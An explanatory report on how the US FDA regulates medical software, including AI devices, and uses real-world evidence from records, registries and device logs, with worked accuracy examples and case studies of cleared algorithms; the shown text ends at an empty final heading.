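# Real-world evidence from deployed medical software: its use in regulatory decisions and its limits for systems that learn

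## Medical devices, software and the evidence regulators ask for

In the regulation of medical products, real-world evidence is clinical evidence drawn from ordinary health care, including patients' records, insurance claims, registries and device logs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices may be sold in the United States, and its device centre published its first guidance on real-world evidence in 2017. Software has since become a large part of what the centre reviews. Programs now measure tumours on scans, detect irregular heart rhythms and warn when patients are getting worse. Many use artificial intelligence (AI), usually machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples.

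### When software is a medical device

US law treats a program as a medical device when its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment, prevention, cure or mitigation of disease. A device's intended use is the purpose, patients and setting for which the FDA authorizes it, and its sponsor is the company or body that submits it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including programs for hospital administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle and for keeping patient records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The Act also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a patient's care, but the boundary for this software is harder to draw.

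The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January, explains which decision support software counts as a medical device. Software falls outside the device definition only if it meets four conditions. It must not process a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or sensor, or a pattern, meaning repeated measurements of such a signal. It must use the kind of medical information that clinicians exchange about a patient. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional and leave the judgement to them (software that advises patients or their carers is a device). The professional must also be able to check the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

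Nearly identical programs can be regulated differently. A single blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so a program that analyses the stream is a device. The FDA also considers urgency. It does not intend to enforce the device requirements against a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same program would remain under its oversight if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. This is because the FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, which grows when they have no time to think. Software that sounds an alarm for stroke or for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it uses only the patient's record.

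Observers differ on how far the 2026 text loosened the rules. The law firm Cooley calls the updates incremental in the title of its commentary, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), whereas the Congressional Research Service sees a somewhat deregulatory approach in this guidance and a companion one on wellness products. The change matters greatly for evidence because a maker whose program falls outside the definition does not have to give the FDA any.

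### Three routes to the market

A device needs the FDA's permission before it goes on sale, unless its risk is low. This permission is called an authorization, whichever of three routes the sponsor takes to get it.

The usual route is the 510(k), in which the sponsor shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Under the test in the FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), a draft guidance, the two devices must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technology, or the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Because the test is a comparison, laboratory and bench tests often suffice. The FDA may want clinical data when the new device has different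 indications or technology, when non-clinical testing cannot establish equivalence, or when a new or greater risk has been identified in the predicate. According to the *De Novo Preparation Guide* from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), 10–15% of 510(k)s require clinical data.

The De Novo request is for novel devices of low to moderate risk, which have no predicate. NIH's *De Novo Pre-Submission Meetings* (2023) describes the review as a standalone determination of whether the FDA's controls give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and whether its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. DiMe's guide lists clinical data as a requirement, but the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* page asks for them "if applicable", so a sponsor should expect to need them, though not in every case. Once the FDA grants the request, the device can serve as a predicate for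 later 510(k)s.

Premarket approval is the most demanding route and is for high-risk devices, such as those that sustain life. Sponsors have to produce clinical evidence. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* contrasts premarket approval's "independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness" with the comparative standard of the 510(k).

Almost all AI-enabled devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA compares a new device with one already legally marketed. The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, last updated on 4 September 2026. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorizations on the list up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Radiology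 accounted for 76% of the total. Authorizations per year rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. De Novo grants have mattered more than their small number suggests, because 22 of them opened product categories in which the FDA later cleared 181 more devices through the 510(k) route.

The published evidence behind these devices is thin. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices up to 2023. Public summaries gave study details for 53% of them, and only six had a randomized trial. The median sample size, where reported, was 300. Of the 717 radiology devices in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, 5% had been tested prospectively, meaning that researchers collected the data after the study began, and 8% had been tested with a human in the loop. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues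 (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 devices to registered trials. Three of those trials had a main endpoint that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

These counts cover only public evidence, and the FDA sees more. The FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, notes that the summaries leave out most of what a sponsor may submit. Abulibdeh and colleagues found their trials through registry numbers in FDA summaries, which would miss some trials that hospitals ran after clearance. Even so, a company with a trial showing fewer deaths has a strong reason to advertise it, so the true number is unlikely to be many times larger than three.

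### Real-world data and real-world evidence

When a device goes on sale with little clinical evidence, the care that follows is the obvious source of more. The FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025), which replaced the 2017 guidance, defines real-world data as routinely collected data on patients' health or care, from sources such as health records, insurance claims, registries and device logs. It defines real-world evidence as clinical evidence on a product's use, benefits or risks that comes from analysing such data. Even a million hospital records become evidence only when someone asks a question, selects the relevant patients and analyses their data, and the resulting evidence can be good or bad.

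The FDA uses the term "traditional clinical studies" only for studies that use no real-world data. In a typical one, researchers write a protocol, recruit patients who fit it, decide who gets the device and measure outcomes on a schedule. In routine care, a doctor decides who gets the device and when to test, and a billing office may choose the code that ends up in the database, without the researcher's question in mind. The FDA says that some traditional studies are narrow but give more control over error and bias, while studies that draw on real-world data may include broader clinical experience.

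Whether evidence is real-world depends on where the data come from, and this is easy to confuse with whether the study is randomized or observational. A randomized trial can collect its outcomes from health records. The FDA gives a hypothetical example of a study that uses both kinds of data, in which the sponsor of an implant records short-term results under a protocol and then tracks readmissions and repeat treatments through insurance claims.

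Routine data on medical devices cover patients whom trials tend to leave out, and can run for longer than a sponsor could afford to follow volunteers. Because the data already exist, using them saves money and can bring a product to market sooner. They may also be the only option where assigning patients to treatments would be unethical. The FDA may rely only on what its regulations call valid scientific evidence, and real-world evidence can qualify. *Real-World Evidence*, an April 2026 statement from the FDA's device centre by Caños and Tarver, describes growing use of such data to validate software, including software that uses AI.

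### Why software is a special case

Unlike an artificial hip, medical software can log the time, input, output and version number of every run at almost no cost. These logs give sponsors a ready supply of real-world data, and the FDA lists ongoing monitoring of AI-enabled devices among the uses it foresees for such data. However, the logs do not show whether the patient was actually ill, so that information has to come from another source.

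A maker can also replace the software in every hospital overnight. A surgeon who reads ten years of results for a hip implant can assume that the implant stayed the same, but ten years of results for a program may cover a dozen different programs under one name. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the FDA's system evaluates a device at one point in time and presumes that it will stay largely unchanged. Changes that need review generally require a new 510(k) or a supplement to the premarket approval, unless they fall under a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorizes along with the device.

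Locked software gives the same output for the same input until its maker releases a new version. A learning system changes its behaviour after release, either because it trains itself on new data or because its maker retrains it. Some learning systems could in principle adjust continuously, patient by patient. Others change only when the maker releases a retrained model, and behave like locked software between releases.

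Authorized AI devices have generally been locked. The evidence is indirect, because the FDA's list gives each device's decision date, submission number, name, company, review panel and product code, but not whether it keeps learning. Still, a system built around reviewing a fixed product and being told about changes leaves little room for software that changes itself between reviews. The list also shows signs of step-by-step change. Successive versions with separate submissions appear as separate entries, and when Alshahrani merged entries for the same product, the 1,614 authorizations came down to 1,195 devices. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI, which produces new text or images.

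### A worked example

Suppose a hospital runs a program that reads patient records and flags patients likely to have a serious illness such as sepsis. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. The program flags 80 of the ill and 90 of the healthy.

| | Ill | Healthy | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the software flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 80 of 170, or 47%. A nurse who answers an alarm will therefore find an ill patient a little less than half the time, even though the other two figures look good. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because the software is right about 890 of 1,000 patients, while software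 that never flagged anyone would be right about 900.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is. If 50 of the 1,000 patients were ill, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the program would flag 40 ill and 95 healthy patients, and the positive predictive value would drop to 30%.

The number of alarms alone is a poor guide to how many sick patients a program misses, as a real case shows. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning program used at more than half of US hospitals. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. The program in the example flags almost the same share of patients, 17%, but misses only 20% of the ill.

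Software of this kind usually computes a risk for each patient and flags those above a threshold. Two further measures apply to the risks themselves. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If the software is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk turn out to be ill. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the software ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, and 0.5 is chance. Software can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if a faulty update halved every predicted risk, the AUROC would not change.

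Larger populations give more precise estimates. Among the AI devices that reported a study size, the median was 300 patients. A study of that size at this hospital would include about 30 ill people. If the software caught 24 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. Records from 100,000 patients, 10,000 of them ill, would narrow the interval to less than one percentage point either side of the estimate. The larger sample reduces only chance error, and the gain in precision assumes that the records correctly show who was ill.

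## How the FDA decides whether real-world data can count as evidence

### The legal standard

Under Section 860.7 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a sponsor may submit any form of evidence, but the FDA may rely only on valid scientific evidence. This evidence can come from well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories by qualified experts, and reports of "significant human experience with a marketed device". In every case, qualified experts must be able to conclude fairly and responsibly from the evidence that there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

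Real-world evidence can fit several items on that list. A randomized trial that takes its outcomes from health records may be a well-controlled investigation, and a registry study with a comparison group may be a partially controlled one. An analysis of how a device has performed in thousands of patients since its launch fits the last item. Under the regulation, the FDA does not accept isolated case reports, random experience, unsubstantiated opinions or reports without enough detail for scientific evaluation as evidence that a device is safe or effective, though it may use them to identify a device whose safety or effectiveness is questionable. For the hospital in the worked example, the table of 1,000 patients might qualify as evidence if it came with an account of how the hospital established who was ill, but a nurse's memory of one patient whom the alarm saved would not.

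The FDA requires stronger evidence for effectiveness than for safety. Evidence of effectiveness must consist principally of well-controlled investigations, unless the FDA's commissioner authorizes reliance on other valid scientific evidence. Congress allows this exception only if the other evidence is sufficient for experts to conclude that the device will have the effect its maker claims (U.S. Code, 2010). An observational study of effectiveness therefore needs the agency's agreement to accept something less than a controlled investigation.

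The FDA does not apply the full rule to most medical software. Section 860.7 governs device classification, performance standards and premarket approval, whereas a 510(k) depends on equivalence to a predicate device and often contains no clinical data. When a sponsor does submit clinical evidence, the FDA applies the standard of valid scientific evidence "as appropriate", whatever the source of the data.

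The regulation, which dates from 1978, also requires a well-controlled investigation to have a clear objective, a way of choosing patients that limits bias, comparable groups, and a specified control, which may be no treatment, a placebo, an established treatment or earlier patients. The device under test must be standardized in its design and performance. A study of one released version of a program can meet that last condition, but a study that pools a year of results from a program retrained every month can't easily do so. The FDA also uses these principles to decide how much weight other evidence deserves, so submitting an observational study instead doesn't avoid the problem.

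### From the 2017 guidance to the 2025 guidance

The FDA published a draft of its guidance in July 2016 and the final version on 31 August 2017. The guidance was meant to clarify how the agency decides whether real-world data are relevant and reliable enough to support a decision. According to the FDA's notice of publication, it covered the circumstances in which the agency can use real-world evidence, the scientific criteria the data have to meet, and examples of such evidence that had already led to decisions. The FDA explained in the notice that the quality of real-world data varies greatly between sources, that different decisions need different levels of evidence, and that its evidentiary standards "are not changing".

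The 2025 guidance has the same limit. Neither document could have changed the standard, which rests on a regulation and a statute, because a guidance describes the agency's current thinking and binds neither the FDA nor sponsors. The word "should" in these documents marks a recommendation, and a sponsor may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

Congress prompted the revision through section 3629 of the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which became law on 29 December 2022 and directed the FDA to issue or revise guidance on real-world evidence. The FDA had also promised device companies more clarity in the agreement on the fees they pay it for 2023 to 2027. It issued a draft of the revised guidance on 19 December 2023 and the final version on 18 December 2025. The FDA gave companies and its own staff up to 60 days to adjust, and classed the guidance as deregulatory under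 a presidential executive order.

Some of the differences between the draft and the final version are matters of wording. The FDA replaced the term "fit-for-purpose" with the two parts of that test, relevance and reliability. It also removed, from one passage, a warning that studies of real-world data face sources of bias that may be harder to control than those in traditional studies. In the final version, the FDA still asks sponsors to design against bias and acknowledges that biases in an existing data source may limit conclusions about cause. The changes that matter more in practice are new wording on patient-level data, worked examples of when a study needs the FDA's prior permission, and a broader mention of AI.

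### Whether the data can answer the question

The FDA does not endorse one type of real-world data over another or set a score that data must reach. The sponsor assesses how relevant and reliable its data are and submits that assessment, which the agency reviews for the particular decision the data would inform. Data good enough to suggest a hypothesis for a later trial may be too poor to support an authorization.

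To be relevant to a study, data must show who used the device, the outcomes of interest, and other facts about patients that could affect either, and must cover each patient for long enough. The FDA gives the example of a specialist hospital whose patients travel there for a planned procedure but go to the nearest emergency department when something goes wrong, so the hospital's records would not include many of the complications.

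Identifying who used a device can be difficult when the device is software. The FDA recommends recording the device identifier, the part of a device's unique code that shows its maker and its specific version or model. If the data source lacks it, the sponsor can try to identify the device in other ways, such as from clinicians' notes.

When one data source lacks information, the sponsor can link it to another. The FDA wants the linkage method fixed in advance, with checks that linked records belong to the same person. Patients often visit several hospitals, so in data stripped of names the same person may appear several times, and one illness may be counted more than once. If the data leave out some of those hospitals, the patient's history will have gaps.

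In one of the FDA's examples, the sponsor of an implant sought approval for a new use, relying mainly on a systematic review of published studies. To support safety, it linked its own patient database to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Patients with the new condition had more adverse events than other patients with the implant. The FDA had expected this, and the rate was similar to the one in published studies, so the agency approved the new use. The linked data covered far more patients than the published trials and allowed the sponsor to estimate the rates of rare events.

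Timeliness concerns whether data still reflect current care. Records from before a major change in treatment or diagnostic criteria may be too old, however complete they are. Generalizability concerns whether the patients in the study represent those the device is intended for. Rules for including or excluding patients can narrow the sample, so the FDA asks sponsors to consider how each rule affects the match with US patients. If a comparison shows the sample is unrepresentative, the sponsor should analyse how far the findings still apply.

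### Whether the data are sound

Reliability depends first on how the data were collected, which the FDA calls accrual. A sponsor should describe why the data were collected, in what kind of clinic, which coding system was used, and how long entries took to reach the database. The sponsor should also describe any later changes to the data, including those made to protect privacy.

The FDA also looks at the quality and integrity of the data. It wants sponsors to measure how much is missing for each item of data and, if possible, for each patient, and to decide before they begin how much would be unacceptable. If a lot is missing, they should estimate the bias that could result. They should also check whether different hospitals recorded things the same way, and whether any hospital changed its practice during the study.

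The sample has to be large enough for the planned analysis, and matching patients can greatly reduce a real-world sample. Researchers often match each patient who received a device with a similar patient who did not, using a propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with given characteristics would receive the device. In an FDA example, 10% of patients have the device. Among 1,000 patients, that is 100 with it and 900 without. One-to-one matching keeps at most 100 of the 900, which removes about 89% of the comparison group.

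Provenance is the history of the data from original entry to final result. The FDA asks for documentation from the "first instance", meaning the data as the sponsor first received them. A company with direct access to hospital records can start its documentation with what a clinician typed. A company that buys a cleaned dataset starts with the dataset as purchased, and should learn what it can from the seller about the earlier steps. The FDA does not discourage the use of sources that will not share all their procedures, but notes that uncertainty may result if it cannot see those procedures.

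### How a definition can change the result

Data from routine care rarely record exactly what a study is meant to measure. The FDA therefore distinguishes a conceptual definition, such as "heart attack", from an operational one, which sets the time window, the codes to look for and the rule for combining them. It warns that requiring two recorded diagnoses instead of one can greatly change a study's results.

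In the hospital example, suppose that all 100 ill patients have at least one diagnosis code for the illness, but only 70 have two or more. The program flagged 60 of those 70 and 20 of the 30 with a single code. The columns below differ only in the rule for counting a patient as ill.

| | One code is enough | Two codes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients counted as ill | 100 | 70 |
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 60 |
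| Sensitivity | 80% | 86% |
| Specificity | 90% | 88% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 35% |

The stricter rule makes the program look better at finding people who are ill and worse at avoiding false alarms. The rule is right only if the single codes are mostly billing errors rather than genuine cases. A sponsor can find out by checking a sample against a better standard, such as a review of the full records. The FDA recommends writing a protocol for this check too, with the acceptable level of agreement set in advance.

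### The protocol, the causal diagram and the report

The FDA recommends that sponsors finalize the protocol and analysis plan without access to outcome results, because a sponsor that could see the results under both definitions would be tempted to choose the more flattering one. It also asks sponsors to consider who should be kept from the outcomes during later steps, such as building a propensity score. Sponsors should date and explain every revision, and state in the submission whether they finished the plan before the analysis.

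This safeguard is weaker for real-world data than for a trial because the outcomes in old records already exist, and an outsider may find it hard to establish that nobody at the company had looked at them. Showing the protocol to the FDA before the analysis would help, and sponsors can do so through the agency's programme for pre-submission feedback.

The protocol should include a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It helps the sponsor decide which facts about patients the analysis should adjust for. For example, the hospital might compare wards that use its program with wards that don't to find out whether the program reduces deaths.

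If the wards with the program also take the sickest patients, severity affects both the use of the program and the risk of death. Severity is then a confounder, and an analysis that ignores it will make the program look worse than it is. Early antibiotic treatment is a mediator, part of the way the program works, because an alarm may lead to earlier treatment, which may prevent a death. Adjusting for it would hide some of the program's benefit. Both the program and death may shorten a patient's stay, so adjusting for length of stay can create a false association between the two, which statisticians call collider bias.

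The FDA wants the diagram to show every relevant factor, including any that the data source lacks. This is the most useful part of the exercise, because readers can then see which confounders the analysis did not control for. But the diagram depends on the assumptions of the people who drew it, so it will leave out any factor they didn't think of.

After the analysis, the sponsor submits a report with its results, its assessment of relevance and reliability, and an explanation of any departures from the protocol. The report should also explain how the real-world evidence fits with the other clinical evidence. The cover letter should name the data source, its version and the date of extraction, so that reviewers can tell exactly which dataset was used. The sponsor keeps some of the detail on file for inspection.

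Another of the FDA's examples involved most of these steps. A sponsor wanted to extend the approved uses of a device and had run a traditional study in which every patient received it. For comparison, the sponsor used patients in a US registry who had received another device, identified by its device codes. The registry did not routinely collect one important patient characteristic, so the hospitals looked it up in their own records. The registry also could not supply the study's main outcome, so the sponsor proposed using one of the study's secondary outcomes instead, which the FDA found clinically acceptable. The sponsor calculated propensity scores from variables chosen in advance, and the FDA reviewed the scores before the sponsor compared outcomes. Some data were missing, but repeating the analysis under other assumptions did not change the conclusion. The comparison became the primary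 basis for approval.

### Patient-level data

Some holders of health data release only totals or won't let a sponsor see individual patients' records. In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA did not discourage the use of such sources, but noted that uncertainty may arise if the sponsor lacks access to all the necessary data. In the final guidance, the FDA says that a sponsor's inability to obtain patient-level data "does not preclude FDA's evaluation". The sponsor should still try to get the data. If it can't, it should say who has access, consider whether that party could give the data directly to the FDA, and describe whether and how the missing data affect the evidence.

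In a press release on 15 December 2025, the FDA announced that it had removed a key limitation and would accept real-world evidence without always requiring identifiable patient data. The agency presented this as a large step, but on paper it is a small one. *Awash in Data* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, is more guarded, stating that sponsors "may not need" to provide such data for certain types of device submission. The FDA's announcement also refers to identifiable data, while its guidance refers to patient-level data. A file with one row per patient and no names is patient-level but not necessarily identifiable. The guidance goes further than the announcement's headline, since it allows for sources that supply no individual rows.

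The FDA made the change to get treatments to patients faster. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said unnecessary barriers had kept the agency from using real-world evidence to do so, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Fox Business' *FDA rolls back 'red tape' in move aligned with Trump push* reports that he also said only 12 drugs in 14 years had real-world data in their approval applications, and that he blamed onerous requirements. That figure is for drugs, and the 2023 draft for devices had already left room for sources without patient-level access. Makary also said that companies can now submit whatever real-world data they want, but section 860.7 always allowed device makers to do this. The FDA still relies on the data only if they pass its tests of relevance and reliability.

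The best argument against the change is the FDA's own earlier position. *FDA Removes a Major Barrier to Using Real-World Evidence in Regulatory Reviews*, a newsletter from the consultancy The FDA Group, reports that the agency had long considered access to detailed data essential for validating analyses independently. It also reports the FDA's answer, that requiring this access limits the practical use of very large datasets. Both points are valid. A reviewer who receives only the four cells of the hospital's table can recalculate the sensitivity, but can't check whether the hospital counted anyone twice or how a two-code definition would affect the result. The holder of the data could run those checks and return the totals, which would answer part of the objection, but the reviewer would still have to trust the holder's work. That is a weaker safeguard than the FDA had when it could repeat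 the analysis itself.

### When collecting data needs permission

An investigational device exemption (IDE) lets a company ship a device for a clinical study without meeting some of the requirements for devices on sale. Sponsors often need an approved IDE before a study begins. For a device already on the market, the need for one depends mainly on whether the study changes patients' care. The FDA's guidance gives three hypothetical cases.

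The first case is the implant study described earlier, which combines planned follow-up with insurance claims. It needs an IDE application because the sponsor is testing a new use, a research protocol determines who gets the implant and how doctors follow them up, and the device could seriously harm patients. In the second case, a sponsor studies hospital records at least a year old to see how doctors have used its implant, including for unapproved uses. This study needs no application because doctors had already made every decision during ordinary care.

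In the third case, the study follows patients forward in time and still needs no IDE application. Doctors treat patients as they normally would, and the hospital copies data from procedures outside the device's labelled use into a separate module for the study. Neither following patients forward nor including unapproved uses requires an IDE, as long as collecting the data does not influence treatment.

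The same reasoning creates a difficulty for diagnostic software, because the more thoroughly a hospital checks who was really ill, the more likely its study is to need an IDE. The hospital in the worked example could analyse last year's alarms without one. But to learn how many ill patients the program misses, it might order extra tests for patients the program did not flag. Those tests would be for research, and the FDA notes that certain follow-up activities performed for research may warrant an IDE application. Rules on ethics review and patients' consent may apply whether or not the study needs an IDE.

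### Where the guidance stops

The guidance does not cover adverse event reports, in which companies, hospitals and others tell the FDA about suspected harm from a device. It also excludes non-clinical data, systematic reviews and the reuse of data from traditional clinical studies. Sponsors can still use real-world data to investigate a safety signal, and the FDA lists this among the uses it expects.

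The guidance contains little advice on AI. The 2023 draft listed retraining AI-enabled devices as a use of real-world data. In the final version, the FDA widened this to training and ongoing monitoring throughout a device's life, and added algorithm development. It did not explain how often a sponsor should check an AI device's performance, how large a fall should prompt action, or how to combine results from successive versions. For AI, a footnote refers readers to other FDA web pages.

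Parts of the general test are relevant to software that changes. A protocol should identify the device under study, and a sponsor should document any changes over time in how hospitals collect data or define a disease. But these recommendations treat the device as fixed while allowing for changes in care and records.

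## How real-world data have supported decisions on software

The FDA's 2025 guidance ends with examples that are mostly generalized from real decisions and don't name the products. Two collections of cases from the agency's device centre include product names, sample sizes and endpoints. *Examples of Real-World Evidence (RWE) Used in Medical Device Regulatory Decisions* (2021) covers 90 decisions from fiscal years 2012 to 2019. *Examples of Real-World Evidence Used in Medical Device Regulatory Decisions* (April 2026) adds 73 from fiscal years 2020 to 2025: 44 clearances under 510(k), 7 De Novo grants, 21 premarket approvals or supplements to them, and one exemption for a device for a rare condition.

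### Two kinds of evidence under one name

In both collections, the FDA uses "real-world evidence" for two different kinds of study. In one, a company runs its algorithm on records that hospitals kept for their own purposes and checks how often the output was right. In the other, it studies people who already use the software. Both use data from routine care or everyday life, but a company can do the first kind before any clinician or patient has used the software.

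The count below starts with the 17 of the 73 newer cases that the FDA tagged as digital health. Sixteen of these also have the validation tag, and in each the sponsor had tested an algorithm on patients' records, recordings or scans. The other is Nerivio, a nerve stimulator for migraine that patients control from a phone. It is a borderline case because the treatment is an electrical current. The count also includes Luminopia, a treatment for children with amblyopia (lazy eye), which lacks the digital health tag but which the FDA calls a digital therapy device in the case title. The count excludes defibrillators and other hardware that contains software.

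| | 2012–2019 | 2020–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm tested on patient records | 2 | 16 |
| Data from software already in use | 1 | 1 (2 with Nerivio) |
| All cases in the collection | 90 | 73 |

The growth in the first row comes partly from how the FDA chose its cases. For the earlier collection, the FDA began to include 510(k) clearances, the usual route for AI software, only in 2018. Both collections also contain only selected examples. Tidepool Loop, an insulin-dosing app that the FDA cleared in January 2023 based on an observational study, falls within the later period but is missing from the 73 cases. Twelve of the 16 record tests concern the heart and circulation and only two concern radiology, although most AI authorizations are in radiology. Developers of radiology software often test it on scans from ordinary care, so the low number probably reflects the FDA's choice of examples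 more than what companies submit.

### Testing an algorithm on patient records

The method is broadly the same for every disease. The sponsor obtains records, runs the software on them and compares its output with a reference standard, the best available account of which patients had the condition. The table of 1,000 patients in the worked example could come from such a test. The hospital would run the program on last year's records and compare the patients it flagged with the 100 who turned out to be ill.

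The FDA lists real-world evidence as a primary source of clinical evidence in all 16 cases. Nine sponsors looked back at a group of past patients, three compared known cases with people free of the disease, and one compared brain maps with published ones. Only three collected any of their data prospectively. The FDA gives each study's design, sample and endpoints but no accuracy results, so readers can see what kind of evidence the agency accepted but not how well the products performed. Three clearances from 2024 illustrate the range.

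| | CLEWICU (K233216) | eCART (K233253) | Tempus ECG-AF (K233549) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Predicts failing circulation in critical care | Scores ward patients' risk of getting worse | Flags risk of an irregular heart rhythm from a heart tracing |
| Sample | 11,603 patient stays | 1,769,461 past hospital encounters and 205,946 followed prospectively | 4,017 patients aged 65–89 |
| Reference standard | Labels from a tagging system that the sponsor had checked against physicians | Outcomes in the hospitals' data | Two manual reviews of each patient's chart |
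| Endpoint | Instability that needs drug support, or low risk of deterioration | Deterioration or death within 24 hours of a score | Atrial fibrillation or flutter within 12 months |

CLEW Medical's CLEWICU estimates how likely a patient is to develop haemodynamic instability, in which the circulation fails and the patient needs drugs to support it. It also identifies patients at low risk. The FDA first cleared it for intensive care in January 2021. CLEW built a tagging system to label which patients in past hospital stays had become unstable, checked the system against physicians' readings, and then treated its labels as correct. This let the company label far more stays than physicians could have read. But if the tagging system and the algorithm make the same mistake, the test will count it as a correct answer.

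The clearance in the table, from January 2024, extended CLEWICU from intensive care to all critical care areas of a hospital. The company used 6,534 stays from a University of Massachusetts dataset and 5,069 from MIMIC-III, a public research database. It gave the algorithm fewer inputs than before and showed that the results still met the statistical criteria from the first clearance. This is a sensible way to test software for units where staff take fewer measurements, but both datasets come from intensive care, so the test included no patients from other units. MIMIC-III covers admissions from 2001 to 2012, and treatment had changed by 2024.

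eCART, from the company AgileMD, had by far the largest sample of the 16. Its retrospective study covered 934,454 patients in three health systems between 2009 and 2023. The sponsor fixed two thresholds in advance, a score of 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk, and compared them with what happened to each patient over the next 24 hours. It then repeated the test on 151,233 patients in 2023 and 2024. The repeat matters more than its smaller size suggests, because it shows whether thresholds set earlier still work on later patients.

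The sample is large enough to leave little chance error, but all the encounters come from three health systems, and results might differ at a hospital that measures vital signs less often. Of the two endpoints, death is hard to dispute, but "clinical deterioration" depends on the sponsor's definition. It is also unclear from the FDA's entry whether ward staff could see the scores during the prospective study. If they could, a patient they saved by acting on a score would be counted as a false alarm.

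Tempus ECG-AF analyzes an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and gives a yes-or-no answer about the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes. The patients in its study had all had an ECG as part of their usual care. Reviewers read each patient's chart twice to establish whether a clinician had diagnosed atrial fibrillation or the related atrial flutter. The second reading reduces errors, but a chart review cannot find cases that were never diagnosed, and atrial fibrillation often comes and goes without symptoms. Some patients whom the study counted as false positives may therefore have had the condition.

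### How good the reference standard is

Record tests depend heavily on this comparison, which varies a good deal across the 16 cases. Fifth Eye used one of the firmest standards to test its Analytic for Hemodynamic Instability, which looks for signs of failing circulation in an ECG. The test covered 222 patients at the University of Michigan who also had a line in an artery measuring their blood pressure continuously, so the software's output could be compared with a direct measurement taken at the same time.

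When Fifth Eye later sought clearance to predict future episodes, it analysed 65,969 time windows. Windows from one patient resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of separate patients would. The company allowed for this with bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples from the data.

Human judgement is a softer standard. Two of the cases, SomnoMetry and DeepRESP, are programs that score sleep recordings, and their sponsors compared them with clinicians' manual scoring. This can show that the software agrees with a clinician, but not that it is better than one. Both sponsors also set out to confirm that there was no statistically significant difference from the predicate device. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence of equivalence in a small study, which will often miss a real difference. SomnoMetry's study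 had 201 patients. A stricter design would state in advance the largest acceptable difference and show that the true difference is probably smaller.

Software can also be judged against later events. SignalHF uses data from implanted defibrillators and pacemakers to warn of worsening heart failure. Its maker, Implicity, compared the alerts with hospital admissions in the French national health database, using a validation group of 3,678 patients. One endpoint counted only correct alerts that came at least 15 days before the admission, so it measured whether the warning would have left time to act. SignalHF counts as a record test because the implants were already in use but the algorithm was new.

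### When the sample has too many ill patients

Some sponsors assemble known cases and controls instead of using unselected patients, because a study of a rare disease would otherwise need an enormous sample. To test Viz HCM, which looks for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle) in an ECG, Viz.ai used 291 patients with the disease and 2,905 without it. Estimates of sensitivity and specificity from such a sample can still be accurate if the cases and controls resemble the patients whom doctors will test in practice. The positive predictive value in the sample will not match the value in practice, because the disease is far more common in the sample.

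Suppose the hospital's program from the worked example, with its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, were applied to the Viz.ai sample, where 9% of patients have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. It would flag about 233 patients with the disease and 291 without it, so 44% of flagged patients would be ill. Researchers commonly estimate that about 1 in 500 adults has the disease. Among 100,000 unselected adults, the program would correctly flag 160 and wrongly flag 9,980, so fewer than 2% of those flagged would have the disease. Doctors do not order ECGs at random, so the true figure in a clinic would lie somewhere between these two percentages.

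### What a test on records leaves out

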